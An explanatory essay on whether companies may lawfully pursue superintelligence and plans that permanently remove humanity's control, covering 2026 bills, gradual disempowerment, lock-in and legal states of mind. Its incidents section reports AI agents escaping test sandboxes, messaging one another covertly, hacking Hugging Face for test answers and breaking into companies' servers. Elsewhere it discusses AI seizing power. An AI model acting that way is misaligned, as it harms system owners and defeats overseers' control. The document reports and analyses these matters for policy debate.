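# Whether it should be legal for companies to pursue plans that permanently remove humanity's control over the future

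## The question and the background it needs

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at almost every kind of intellectual work. Some researchers, including some at those companies, think that people could permanently lose control of such AI. In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed bills that would ban attempts to build it.

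The question is whether the law should let a company carry out an announced plan to build AI of this kind and let it run a growing share of research, business and government. If the plan works, AI systems will end up making the important decisions, and no electorate, parliament or court will be able to reverse them. If the plan goes wrong in a way that the company's own engineers foresaw, the systems will escape their operators' control, and people will end up in the same position.

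### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms people in most or all kinds of intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, often refers to AI at roughly the human level, but the term is vague about which humans and which tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) therefore defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Superintelligence is well beyond that level. Aguirre compares AGI with individual people and superintelligence with whole companies and nations.

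The line between AGI and superintelligence is blurred, and a law would have to draw it somewhere. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Sanders and Casar, who sponsor the American bill, use "superintelligence" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* for any system that can match people across a broad range of tasks, which includes much of what others call AGI.

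Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Human researchers do most of the designing at the start. As AI takes over more of their work, each generation of systems can arrive sooner than the last, and Aguirre expects runaway growth in ability once AI is as good at AI research as the people who do it now. People disagree about how fast this would happen, since each generation still needs chips, electricity and time for experiments. This matters to lawmakers because there could be very little time between the arrival of a system that people can still correct and one that they cannot.

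### How the question reached legislatures

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In a 2023 essay, he argued that developers should stop before building superhuman general-purpose AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, a longer version of that essay, he proposes that governments cap the computing power used to train and run AI. He would delay superintelligence, rather than ban it for ever, until scientists and institutions can handle it. Humanity as a whole would then decide whether to build it, because the decision would be irreversible.

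In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 public figures issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The campaign defines a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories asked governments to agree on such lines, with means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026, which is now less than a month away, but did not say which lines. The organisers give examples, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, but endorse none in particular. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* said at the time that American opposition would probably keep the call from changing much. The list has since grown to more than 300 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

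In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel made a blunter demand in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), proposing that the pursuit of superintelligence itself be made illegal. The House of Lords debated an international moratorium the following month. One speaker, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a fourteen-day limit on experiments with human embryos when no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. The limit is a good precedent for legislating ahead of a technology, but a weaker guide to whether such a rule would hold under commercial pressure. Few embryologists stood to gain much by breaking it, whereas Aguirre describes the reward for automating human labour as a share of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion.

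### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four companies confirmed that their AI models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Most of the models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.

The largest case occurred at OpenAI, which was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, inside virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents found a way to leave one another messages in a piece of shared internal software. They used the same software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for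 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents already had the answers before the break-in, which did not improve their scores. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

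OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later explained that this search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which Claude also had internet access. A scan of that set found a fourth case, from January. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta said its models had also hacked real systems in testing before release. Google's case was the last to emerge. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes how Gemini models got onto the open web in May, during a test by the security firm Irregular, and broke into three companies' servers.

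"Escape" fits some of these cases better than others. OpenAI's agents defeated the company's barriers. In the first three cases Anthropic disclosed, a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left internet access open, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Google's case apparently began with a similar mistake. In the Anthropic and Google cases, the models did not have to break out, but they still entered systems without permission.

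None of these incidents was a permanent loss of control, because people regained it each time. After an alarm went off on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the model chiefly responsible. It calls the affair a "warning shot". Anthropic found its cases in the records of earlier tests, and Gemini reportedly took no information from the servers it entered. The incidents are better evidence of how quickly a company notices trouble. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, about eight weeks before the alarm, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant.

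### The bills of September 2026

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause other advanced AI work until a new regulator has written safety rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cited the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a reason. It also complained that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep their promises to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which had delayed some training runs and the release of Astra after the break-in. But OpenAI released Astra on the day the bill was announced, and a voluntary promise lets the company judge when the danger has passed.

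Sobel introduced a British bill on 8 September, using text written by the campaign group ControlAI. It too would ban superintelligence and commit the government to seeking an international agreement. His campaign began before the incidents made news in the summer, but they strengthened the British case.

Some of the American bill's supporters work in the AI industry. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sceptics reply that such talk is a kind of advertising for AI, and that lawmakers should look instead at the harm AI does on a human scale. Fortune considered the American bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence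 ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill, but that the government does not support it.

### Crimes, licences, civil liability and treaties

A legislature can try to stop a dangerous plan in several ways. One is to make pursuing it a crime, which the state prosecutes and punishes with a fine or prison. Prosecutors normally have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so remaining uncertainty favours the accused.

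A licence reverses that burden. The activity is unlawful until an authority approves it, and the applicant has to show why it should be approved. Drivers need a licence, and so do companies that want to sell a new medicine. Sanders and Casar would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced AI systems.

Civil liability lets someone who has been harmed sue for compensation. The claimant usually has to show that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, which commonly covers defective products, the harm is enough, whether or not the defendant was careless. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* summarises the work of a panel of legal experts, according to whom both routes can already lead to liability for harm from AI in England and Wales.

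A treaty is an agreement that binds states, and it usually applies to companies only once a government passes a law to carry it out. Treaties are appealing here because a system that nobody controls would cross borders, and a national ban applies only within one country.

Aguirre would combine legal caps on computing power with proof of safety before development, strict liability for the most dangerous systems and, later, treaties.

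They also differ in when they apply. Courts award compensation after the harm, although they can sometimes order a defendant to stop beforehand. Licensing applies before any harm occurs. Criminal law can apply before or after harm. A murder conviction requires a death, but drunk driving is an offence even if nobody is hurt.

For most dangers, a legislature can combine rules that apply before harm occurs with rules that apply afterwards, and adjust the mix as it learns from accidents. That works badly when the harm is a permanent loss of human control. A rule that applies afterwards needs a court that still functions and a defendant who still obeys it, and it deters only people who expect to face that court. A prohibition would therefore have to apply beforehand, based on a forecast. Much of the disagreement about such a prohibition is over how good the forecast has to be.

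### Four states of mind

Whether someone has committed a crime often depends on what they meant or knew. Lawyers commonly distinguish four states of mind: intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, ranks them in that order, from most to least blameworthy, and uses the word "purpose" for intention.

| State of mind | Meaning | Everyday example |
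|---|---|---|
| Intention | Acting in order to bring about a result | A man throws a stone at a window to break it. |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of a result without aiming at it | A plumber shuts off a building's water to mend a pipe, knowing that the tenants will have none. |
| Recklessness | Knowingly taking an unjustified risk | A driver in a hurry overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming. |
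| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | A cook leaves oil on a lit stove and goes out, never thinking of fire. |

The line between recklessness and negligence varies, because some statutes extend recklessness to risks that the accused never considered but a reasonable person would have.

The choice among the four determines whom a prohibition would cover. Hardly any company would announce the loss of human control as its goal, so an offence that required intent to cause it would not apply to most developers. Nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face either. Recklessness seems to fit better. As Aguirre points out, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of human extinction, so they would struggle to claim they were unaware of the danger. A prosecutor would still have to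 show that taking the risk was unjustified, and the companies would answer that the benefits justify it, or that a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first.

### What an answer has to settle

As of December 2026, no statute specifically addresses whether a company may pursue a plan that would permanently remove humanity's control over the future. Existing laws cover some conduct that such a plan might involve, such as breaking into other people's computers, but legislators have barely begun to define superintelligence, the technology they might forbid. ControlAI, which promoted an amendment in the British parliament on emergency powers over AI, suggested in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the text could become the first legal definition of superintelligence.

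We first need to define what it would mean for humanity to lose control of its future permanently, and when a company counts as pursuing a plan that leads there. We can then tell how much the law already forbids. The next step is to weigh the argument for a prohibition against the objection that humanity may give up control by choice, and against the drawbacks of a prohibition. If the case for a prohibition still holds, lawmakers must decide how much risk should trigger it, who must prove that risk, how to word the offence, and whether anyone could enforce it.

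## What it means for humanity to lose control of its future permanently

Humanity controls its future as long as people can change its course and correct their earlier mistakes, whether through institutions such as parliaments, courts, markets and trade unions or, as a last resort, through revolt. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a similar standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where people have meaningful agency if they have a practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They do not require people to supervise every action or understand every component.

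Controlling an event is different from predicting it, though the two are easy to confuse. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change it. A central bank can raise interest rates when inflation rises, even though it is bad at predicting inflation.

Owning AI systems is also different from controlling them. Medieval kings had a large say in what revenue to collect and how to spend it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but Charles III has no such say. Similarly, someone could hold legal title to a fleet of AI systems, and to everything they earn, without having any real say in what they do.

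Humanity's control of its future is also separate from an operator's control over one machine. OpenAI lost control of some of its agents in July 2026, but humanity's control of its future was never in doubt. Humanity could also lose that control while every AI system does exactly what its operator asked, if the combined result is something that nobody chose and nobody can change.

### Whether anyone controls the future now

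One might object that humanity has no control to lose. Nobody decided to have an industrial revolution, and governments have known about climate change for decades without stopping it.

Humanity can have control over its future without any person or group being in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large social systems respond to people in two ways. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, and unintentionally because economies, states and cultures cannot run without human workers, buyers, taxpayers and soldiers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to paying for labour. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot. Deliberate correction on a global scale is rarer, but it does happen. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the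 chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did.

This shows that humanity has some control, though perhaps not much, and that people do not share it equally. A farmer in Bangladesh, for example, has almost no say over the emissions that contribute to flooding on the farm. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they admit that nobody has a calibrated scale for it and that a single number doesn't show how influence is distributed. Losing control therefore means going from the weak and uneven control that people have today to none, or almost none.

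### Extinction, seizure and handover

Extinction is the simplest way for humanity to lose control of its future, because nobody would be left to have it. It is also hard to bring about. A catastrophe that killed billions would still leave survivors, since people live in scattered places and some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence that AI could wreck the world's institutions therefore does not by itself show that it could kill everyone. The survivors might still govern themselves.

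AI systems could also seize control while people are still alive. The usual argument is that power is useful for almost any goal. A system told to make money or reduce pollution would do better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern would not be in control even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants.

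The comparison shows that a written right of command is not the same as control. But it proves less about people, because unlike ferns, they can say what they want and notice when they do not get it. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding surgery. This works because surgeons accept refusals, so much depends on whether the AI would too. Sienicki and Sienicki add that capable AI need not seek power at all, and that intelligence has little effect on the world without access to tools, money or people. Humanity may also lose control without superintelligence. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a future in which millions of AI systems of merely human ability run much of the economy and its weapons.

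If AI systems seize control, all humans lose it, including the people who built the systems. Aguirre notes that the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China just as the American government would lose control of the United States.

Past dictators needed thousands of helpers, any of whom might disobey, defect or join a coup. A small group that seized power using obedient AI might not need them, because the AI could do the work of soldiers, police and clerks. Everyone else would have lost the institutions through which they could correct that group. This should count as humanity losing control, even though a few people would still have it, because humanity's control means control by people through their institutions, not by whoever happens to be in charge. Someone who takes "humanity" to mean the species could reasonably disagree, so a statute would have to say which meaning it uses.

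Finally, people could deliberately give up control by transferring final decisions to AI systems that they trust more than themselves. This differs from ordinary delegation because people could not take the decisions back. A pensioner who lets a fund manager choose shares, for example, can still sack the manager. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI that shares human aims, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Even if humanity is entitled to make that choice, it would lose control by making it, just as someone who gives away a house no longer owns it. And if a single company or government made the transfer, most people would lose control without having chosen to.

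### How gradual disempowerment would work

People who would never agree to hand over control of their future might still do so through many small decisions, each of which made sense at the time. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. It can happen without anyone seizing control, and without AI systems disobeying anyone or plotting together.

The loss of control could start in the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human staff and human approval loses customers to one that does not. A company can also copy AI for the price of the computing power, without owing it a minimum wage or social security contributions. People who expect a trade to disappear stop training for it, which makes it disappear faster. As wages shrink, a smaller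 share of spending reflects what ordinary people want.

How bad this gets depends on what replaces wages. Kulveit and colleagues call it "relative disempowerment" when people grow richer, perhaps through shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

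Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideas have always spread, but those that ruined their believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume most of what circulates, an idea can spread without human believers, so ruining them would no longer stop it. In a mild early example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in the training data of later AI models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out much the same character in models from other companies.

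Culture also shapes what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this makes cultural disempowerment hard to notice for the people it affects. A worker who loses a job to AI knows it, but someone whose values have slowly shifted under AI's influence wants different things and so sees no reason to resist.

Governments look after their citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and military service. Governments that live on oil revenue need these less and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The same could happen to a state that lived on taxes from AI companies. If AI also staffed the police and the army, there would be no human officers to refuse orders, and the government would no longer have to fear a revolt. Elections might continue as before, with politicians relying on AI to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones.

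Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human control in one of these systems to weaken it in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to fix one system can also move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Countries also compete, so one that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not.

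The argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels rather than measurements. The parallel with oil is reasonable but does not always hold. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Some research has looked for disempowerment in how individuals use chatbots, but a person who lets a chatbot make one decision can still make the next one alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), one such study, treats gradual disempowerment as something more permanent, structural and pervasive.

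### Objections to the mechanism

Davidson objects that people who stop earning wages still own things. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and the owners are people. Competition gives them no reason to let AI own itself, and governments can tax whatever it earns. The result would probably be extreme inequality, with a small number of owners, executives and officials holding power. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power, even though researchers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

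People can own a company without controlling it. Shares have value only while a state enforces shareholders' rights, and an owner who cannot follow what an AI-run company is doing may end up in the King's position. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who were powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so the example fits Davidson's account at least as well as theirs.

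Davidson also finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power. They are few, they would badly want to keep it, and they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming. The argument is plausible if such advisers exist. But the heads of the leading AI companies all signed the statement on extinction risk and still have not managed to agree to stop racing each other.

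Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, from sociology, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also push back. People form movements, demand new policies and change their minds about what a technology is for, often before it has arrived. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. The bills of September 2026 support this view, since their sponsors were reacting to a loss of control that has not happened.

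Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. Timing matters a lot, because a strike works only while employers need workers. Davidson expects a gradual process to leave plenty of time to understand the problem and respond. That seems right about the early stages but much less so about the later ones, when people have lost the usual means of responding.

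Researchers therefore disagree about who would still have control at the end. If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment would leave a few people in control, much as a coup would, though nobody would have to stage one. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, even the people at the top would become figureheads.

### When a loss is permanent

A loss of control is permanent when people can no longer change course and have no realistic way to regain that ability. France lost control of its affairs in 1940 and regained it in 1944, with a lot of help from other countries. If humanity as a whole lost control, the situation would be different, partly because there would be nobody outside humanity to help.

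A claim that humanity has permanently lost control of its future needs an explanation of why recovery would stay out of reach. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimate of the chances of recovery proves that recovery is impossible. This is awkward for lawmakers, because nobody could ever observe that a loss was permanent. They could only infer it from the causes, such as whether people still had any means of acting together and whether something more powerful would stop them.

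Philosophers have mostly discussed permanence as part of the idea of an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom introduced the modern version in 2002, covering any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. Such a dystopia might be one that nobody wants but nobody can change, one that a small group forces on everyone else, or one that most people mistakenly want. These three dystopias are close to the results of gradual disempowerment, seizure by a small group, and a handover that turns out badly, respectively.

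However, an existential catastrophe differs from a permanent loss of control. If AI took over and governed kindly for ever, people would thrive but could never overrule it. They would have permanently lost control, and whether they had also lost their potential would depend on how much self-government is worth. Cappelen and colleagues count as existential catastrophes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of autonomy, where people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. They exclude what they call "mere loss of control", where AI holds political power but people still have a good deal of freedom in private. Conversely, if civilisation collapsed and the survivors could never rebuild it, they would have suffered an existential catastrophe, even though they might run their own villages perfectly well.

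A law against permanently removing humanity's control would rule out some futures that are pleasant to live in. Its supporters need to explain why control matters even in those futures, or argue that nobody can reliably tell them from the unpleasant ones in advance.

### How AI could make lock-in last

Lock-in is a state of affairs that keeps itself in place so firmly that later people cannot change it. *What is lock-in?* lists several definitions. One, which counts any feature of the world that will very probably last for a very long time, is too broad here. The abolition of slavery may last forever because people keep wanting it, and that would not be a loss of control. Under the physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition, values are locked in when a single AI system with stable values has the final say over the world.

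So far, no tyranny has lasted forever. Tyrants die, their heirs have other ideas, officials betray them and foreign armies invade. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI that matches or exceeds human abilities could remove each of these causes of change. Computers can store a detailed description of someone's goals, or an entire AI system that has them, and copy it without error. Operators could then check later systems against the original for drift. AI systems could also do the work of the officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel, and an institution that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

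They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it will happen. It requires AI that reliably keeps its original goals, which developers cannot yet guarantee. If developers learn how to guarantee this, AI will be less likely to seize control for itself, but a small group will find it easier to lock in its own rule.

*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares an AI-enforced constitution to having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, settle every dispute about the American one. Judges reinterpret old texts as society changes, but the ghosts would not have to. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists other events that could fix the course of history for a very long time, such as the settlement of space and the first people who do not die of old age. The second matters because death has removed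 many rulers whom nobody else could.

The obstacles to recovery differ a good deal from one route to another.

| Route | Who still has control | What would prevent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | There are no people left. |
| Seizure by AI systems | No human | The systems resist, and can copy themselves. |
| Seizure by a small group | The group | Obedient AI replaces the helpers who might have rebelled, and may outlast the rulers. |
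| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody, or a few owners and officials | People no longer have work, taxes or military service to withhold. |
| Deliberate handover | Nobody, once it is complete | The terms do not let people take decisions back, or nobody can enforce them. |

### Degrees of irreversibility

Most losses fall somewhere between fully reversible and fully irreversible. An amendment to the American constitution normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. These requirements are demanding but publicly known, and the most recent amendment took effect in 1992. Germany's constitution puts some principles, including human dignity, beyond amendment, but Germans could still adopt a new constitution.

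The extinction of the dodo cannot be undone, although geneticists may one day produce a bird that resembles it. But people who have wiped out one species can still learn from the mistake and protect others. If humanity permanently lost control of its future, people could no longer correct their mistakes, including the loss of control itself.

Humanity has permanently lost control of its future when people could not regain it, even if everyone agreed to. Amending a constitution, by contrast, takes a lot of effort and the agreement of a great many people, but those people have the power to do it.

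### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversible choices, such as developing wild land, call for extra caution. Someone who preserves a valley this year can still dam it next year, but no one can restore the valley once it is dammed. If next year might bring better information, preserving the valley has an additional value, called option value, because it keeps the choice open. This value exists even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk.

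Suppose that launching a powerful AI system has a 95% chance of being worth +100 and a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss worth −1,000, in arbitrary units. Waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 10 but reveals which case holds, so people launch the system only if it is safe.

| Choice | If the system is safe (0.95) | If it is disastrous (0.05) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | +100 | −1,000 | 45 |
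| Wait, then decide | +90 | −10 | 85 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Launching now looks like a good bet, because 45 is better than nothing. Waiting is worth almost twice as much.

People might wait and learn nothing. Let q be the chance that they learn the truth. If they do, the choice is worth 95 before subtracting the 10 lost by waiting. If they don't, they launch anyway and take the original gamble, worth 45 before the same subtraction. Waiting is then worth 95q + 45(1 − q) − 10 = 35 + 50q. This is more than 45 whenever q is greater than 0.2, so a one-in-four chance of learning the truth would be enough to justify the delay.

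This result depends on the disaster being permanent. Suppose people could undo it once they noticed it, so that the loss was 100 instead of 1,000. Launching now would be worth 95 − 5 = 90, while waiting would still be worth only 85, even if it was certain to reveal the truth. When people can fix a mistake, it often makes sense to go ahead without waiting to learn more.

Some of the example's assumptions are doubtful. It treats the probabilities as known, but experts disagree wildly about them. If the chance of disaster was below 1%, launching now would be better than waiting, even if waiting gave us certain knowledge. If it was above about 9%, launching without further knowledge would be worse than never launching. The example also assigns a finite value to a permanent loss. Some people would refuse to do so, but treating the loss as infinitely bad would rule out anything with the slightest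 chance of causing it, including many ordinary activities.

It also assumes that people learn by waiting. Many AI developers say they learn how to make systems safe by building them. If so, a pause might have a low q unless safety research on existing systems continued during it.

This calculation also assumes that nobody else launches a system during the delay. Suppose instead that a rival launches an equally risky one with probability r before anyone has learned anything. Waiting is then worth 85 − 50r to the world, which is better than launching now unless r is above 0.8. If the rival's system is twice as likely to end in disaster, the threshold drops to about 0.38. A careful developer with reckless competitors therefore has a real argument for launching first, but only if it is in fact more careful than they are.

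Finally, the example has a single decision-maker who receives all the gains and bears all the losses. A company does not bear all the losses, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. If it stood to gain 100 and could lose at most 100, launching now would be worth 90 to the company and waiting 85. It would launch, even though waiting would be better for the world as a whole.

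## When a company counts as pursuing such a plan

A company can follow a plan that ends in a permanent loss of human control without wanting that outcome. It may see the danger and go ahead anyway, or never look for it. A prohibition has to specify which companies it covers, and five hypothetical companies illustrate most of the possible cases.

| Company | Its plan | What it expects to happen to human control |
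|---|---|---|
| A | Build AI successors that will run the world in place of people | People will lose control, which is the point. |
| B | Build superintelligence and keep it under control | It promises to keep control, but puts the chance of failure at 5%. |
| C | Automate its own AI research to keep up with rivals | It has made no estimate. |
| D | Sell systems that make decisions for banks, employers and governments | Its own product will change little, but all such products together will slowly leave people without a say. |
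| E | Help its executives take over a state, using AI that obeys them | The executives will have control of the state, and nobody else will. |

### Aiming at a result and foreseeing it

The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed that we test whether someone is aiming at a result by asking whether their plan would have failed without it. A dentist who drills a tooth expects the patient to feel some pain, but has not failed if the patient feels none. Company A's plan has failed if people are still in charge at the end, whereas Company B would welcome that result.

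Foreseeing a result can count as intending it if the result is almost certain. In a textbook example, a man puts a bomb on an airliner to claim the insurance on a parcel. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but nobody would call their deaths an accident. In England, the House of Lords ruled in 1998 that a jury may find intention if death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. The Model Penal Code classes this state of mind as knowledge rather than purpose, but still treats the killing as murder.

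Company B neither intends to lose control nor knows that it will, since a 5% chance is far from virtual certainty. Company E's executives do intend other people to lose control, because otherwise they cannot rule alone. But a coup in one country leaves the rest of humanity free, so the executives intend humanity as a whole to lose control only if they also plan to dominate other countries.

Almost no real company fits case A. A few researchers welcome the idea of AI successors, but a company needs investors, customers and staff, and most of them don't want to be replaced. One of the closest examples is Mechanize, a start-up launched in 2025 to make it possible to automate the whole economy. Even its plan is to replace people as workers, not as decision-makers, although replacing workers might lead to replacing decision-makers.

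Company B intends to build superintelligence but does not aim to cause a loss of control. However careful it is, B would intentionally break a law against building superintelligence, but under a law against causing a loss of control, it would at most have taken a risk. Lawmakers who want to cover B can therefore keep a strict requirement of intention if they forbid building the technology rather than causing a loss of control.

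B might reply that it intends to switch the system on only if B can control it. Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. A burglar who plans to steal only if the owner is out still intends to steal. B's condition would be a good defense under a law against losing control, but not under a law against superintelligence itself. Even under the first law, B would need some way to check whether it can control the system, and would really have to stop if it could not.

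### Taking the risk without the aim

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Company B's estimate shows that it knew of the risk, so the remaining question is whether the risk was justified. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in twenty if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to it. B could argue that its technology will save many lives, but not everyone exposed to the risk has agreed to it.

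Company C has not estimated the risk, but it can still be reckless, just as someone who fires a rifle into a dark wood can be reckless without working out the odds of hitting a walker. If C's managers have discussed the danger, C is in much the same position as B. If the danger never occurred to them, C is only negligent, although that would be hard to believe of anyone running an AI company in 2026.

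C might also avoid finding out how large the risk is. American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that this requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who suspects a 5% chance of disaster does not believe disaster is highly probable. So a law that required knowledge would reward C for not measuring the risk, and even a law that required only recklessness would make B easier to convict than C.

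Company D is the hardest to fit into criminal law. Suppose it sells software that approves loans and ranks job applicants. It can truthfully say that if it closed tomorrow, its customers would buy something similar and people would lose influence just as quickly. D may accept the argument about gradual disempowerment and still be right that its own contribution is negligible. Saying that D is pursuing a plan to remove humanity's control is a stretch, since nobody has such a plan. No single driver causes smog either, and governments address it by limiting emissions from every car. The equivalent for D might be a rule that a person must be able to reverse certain decisions.

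### What the companies have said and done

The leading developers resemble Company B in their goals and Company C in their reasons for hurrying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. That October he announced a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wants to build superintelligence, and his answer to the danger is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. This might prevent a small group from seizing power, but it assumes that people can direct a superintelligence.

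Anthropic's plans became clearer in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus required to sell shares to the public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads it as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That is very nearly case C, except that Anthropic studies the risk and has written that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems.

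Sanders's office accuses Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of neglecting their promises to stop or pause. Anthropic's date from 2023, and Meta's and OpenAI's from 2025. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, describing it in the announcement as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Fortune judged that the company's own rules now constrain it much less.

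OpenAI has pledged that if it reaches "critical", the highest level on its own risk scale, it will pause development until it can build better controls. Beatrice Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level. OpenAI had not then said whether it agreed.

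Promises like these could help a prosecutor. A company that has written down when it would stop has described what it thinks a careful developer would do, so if it continues past that point, it will struggle to argue that the risk was justified. But a prosecutor won't have this evidence against a company that never made a promise, and a company can rewrite its promise before the condition for stopping is met.

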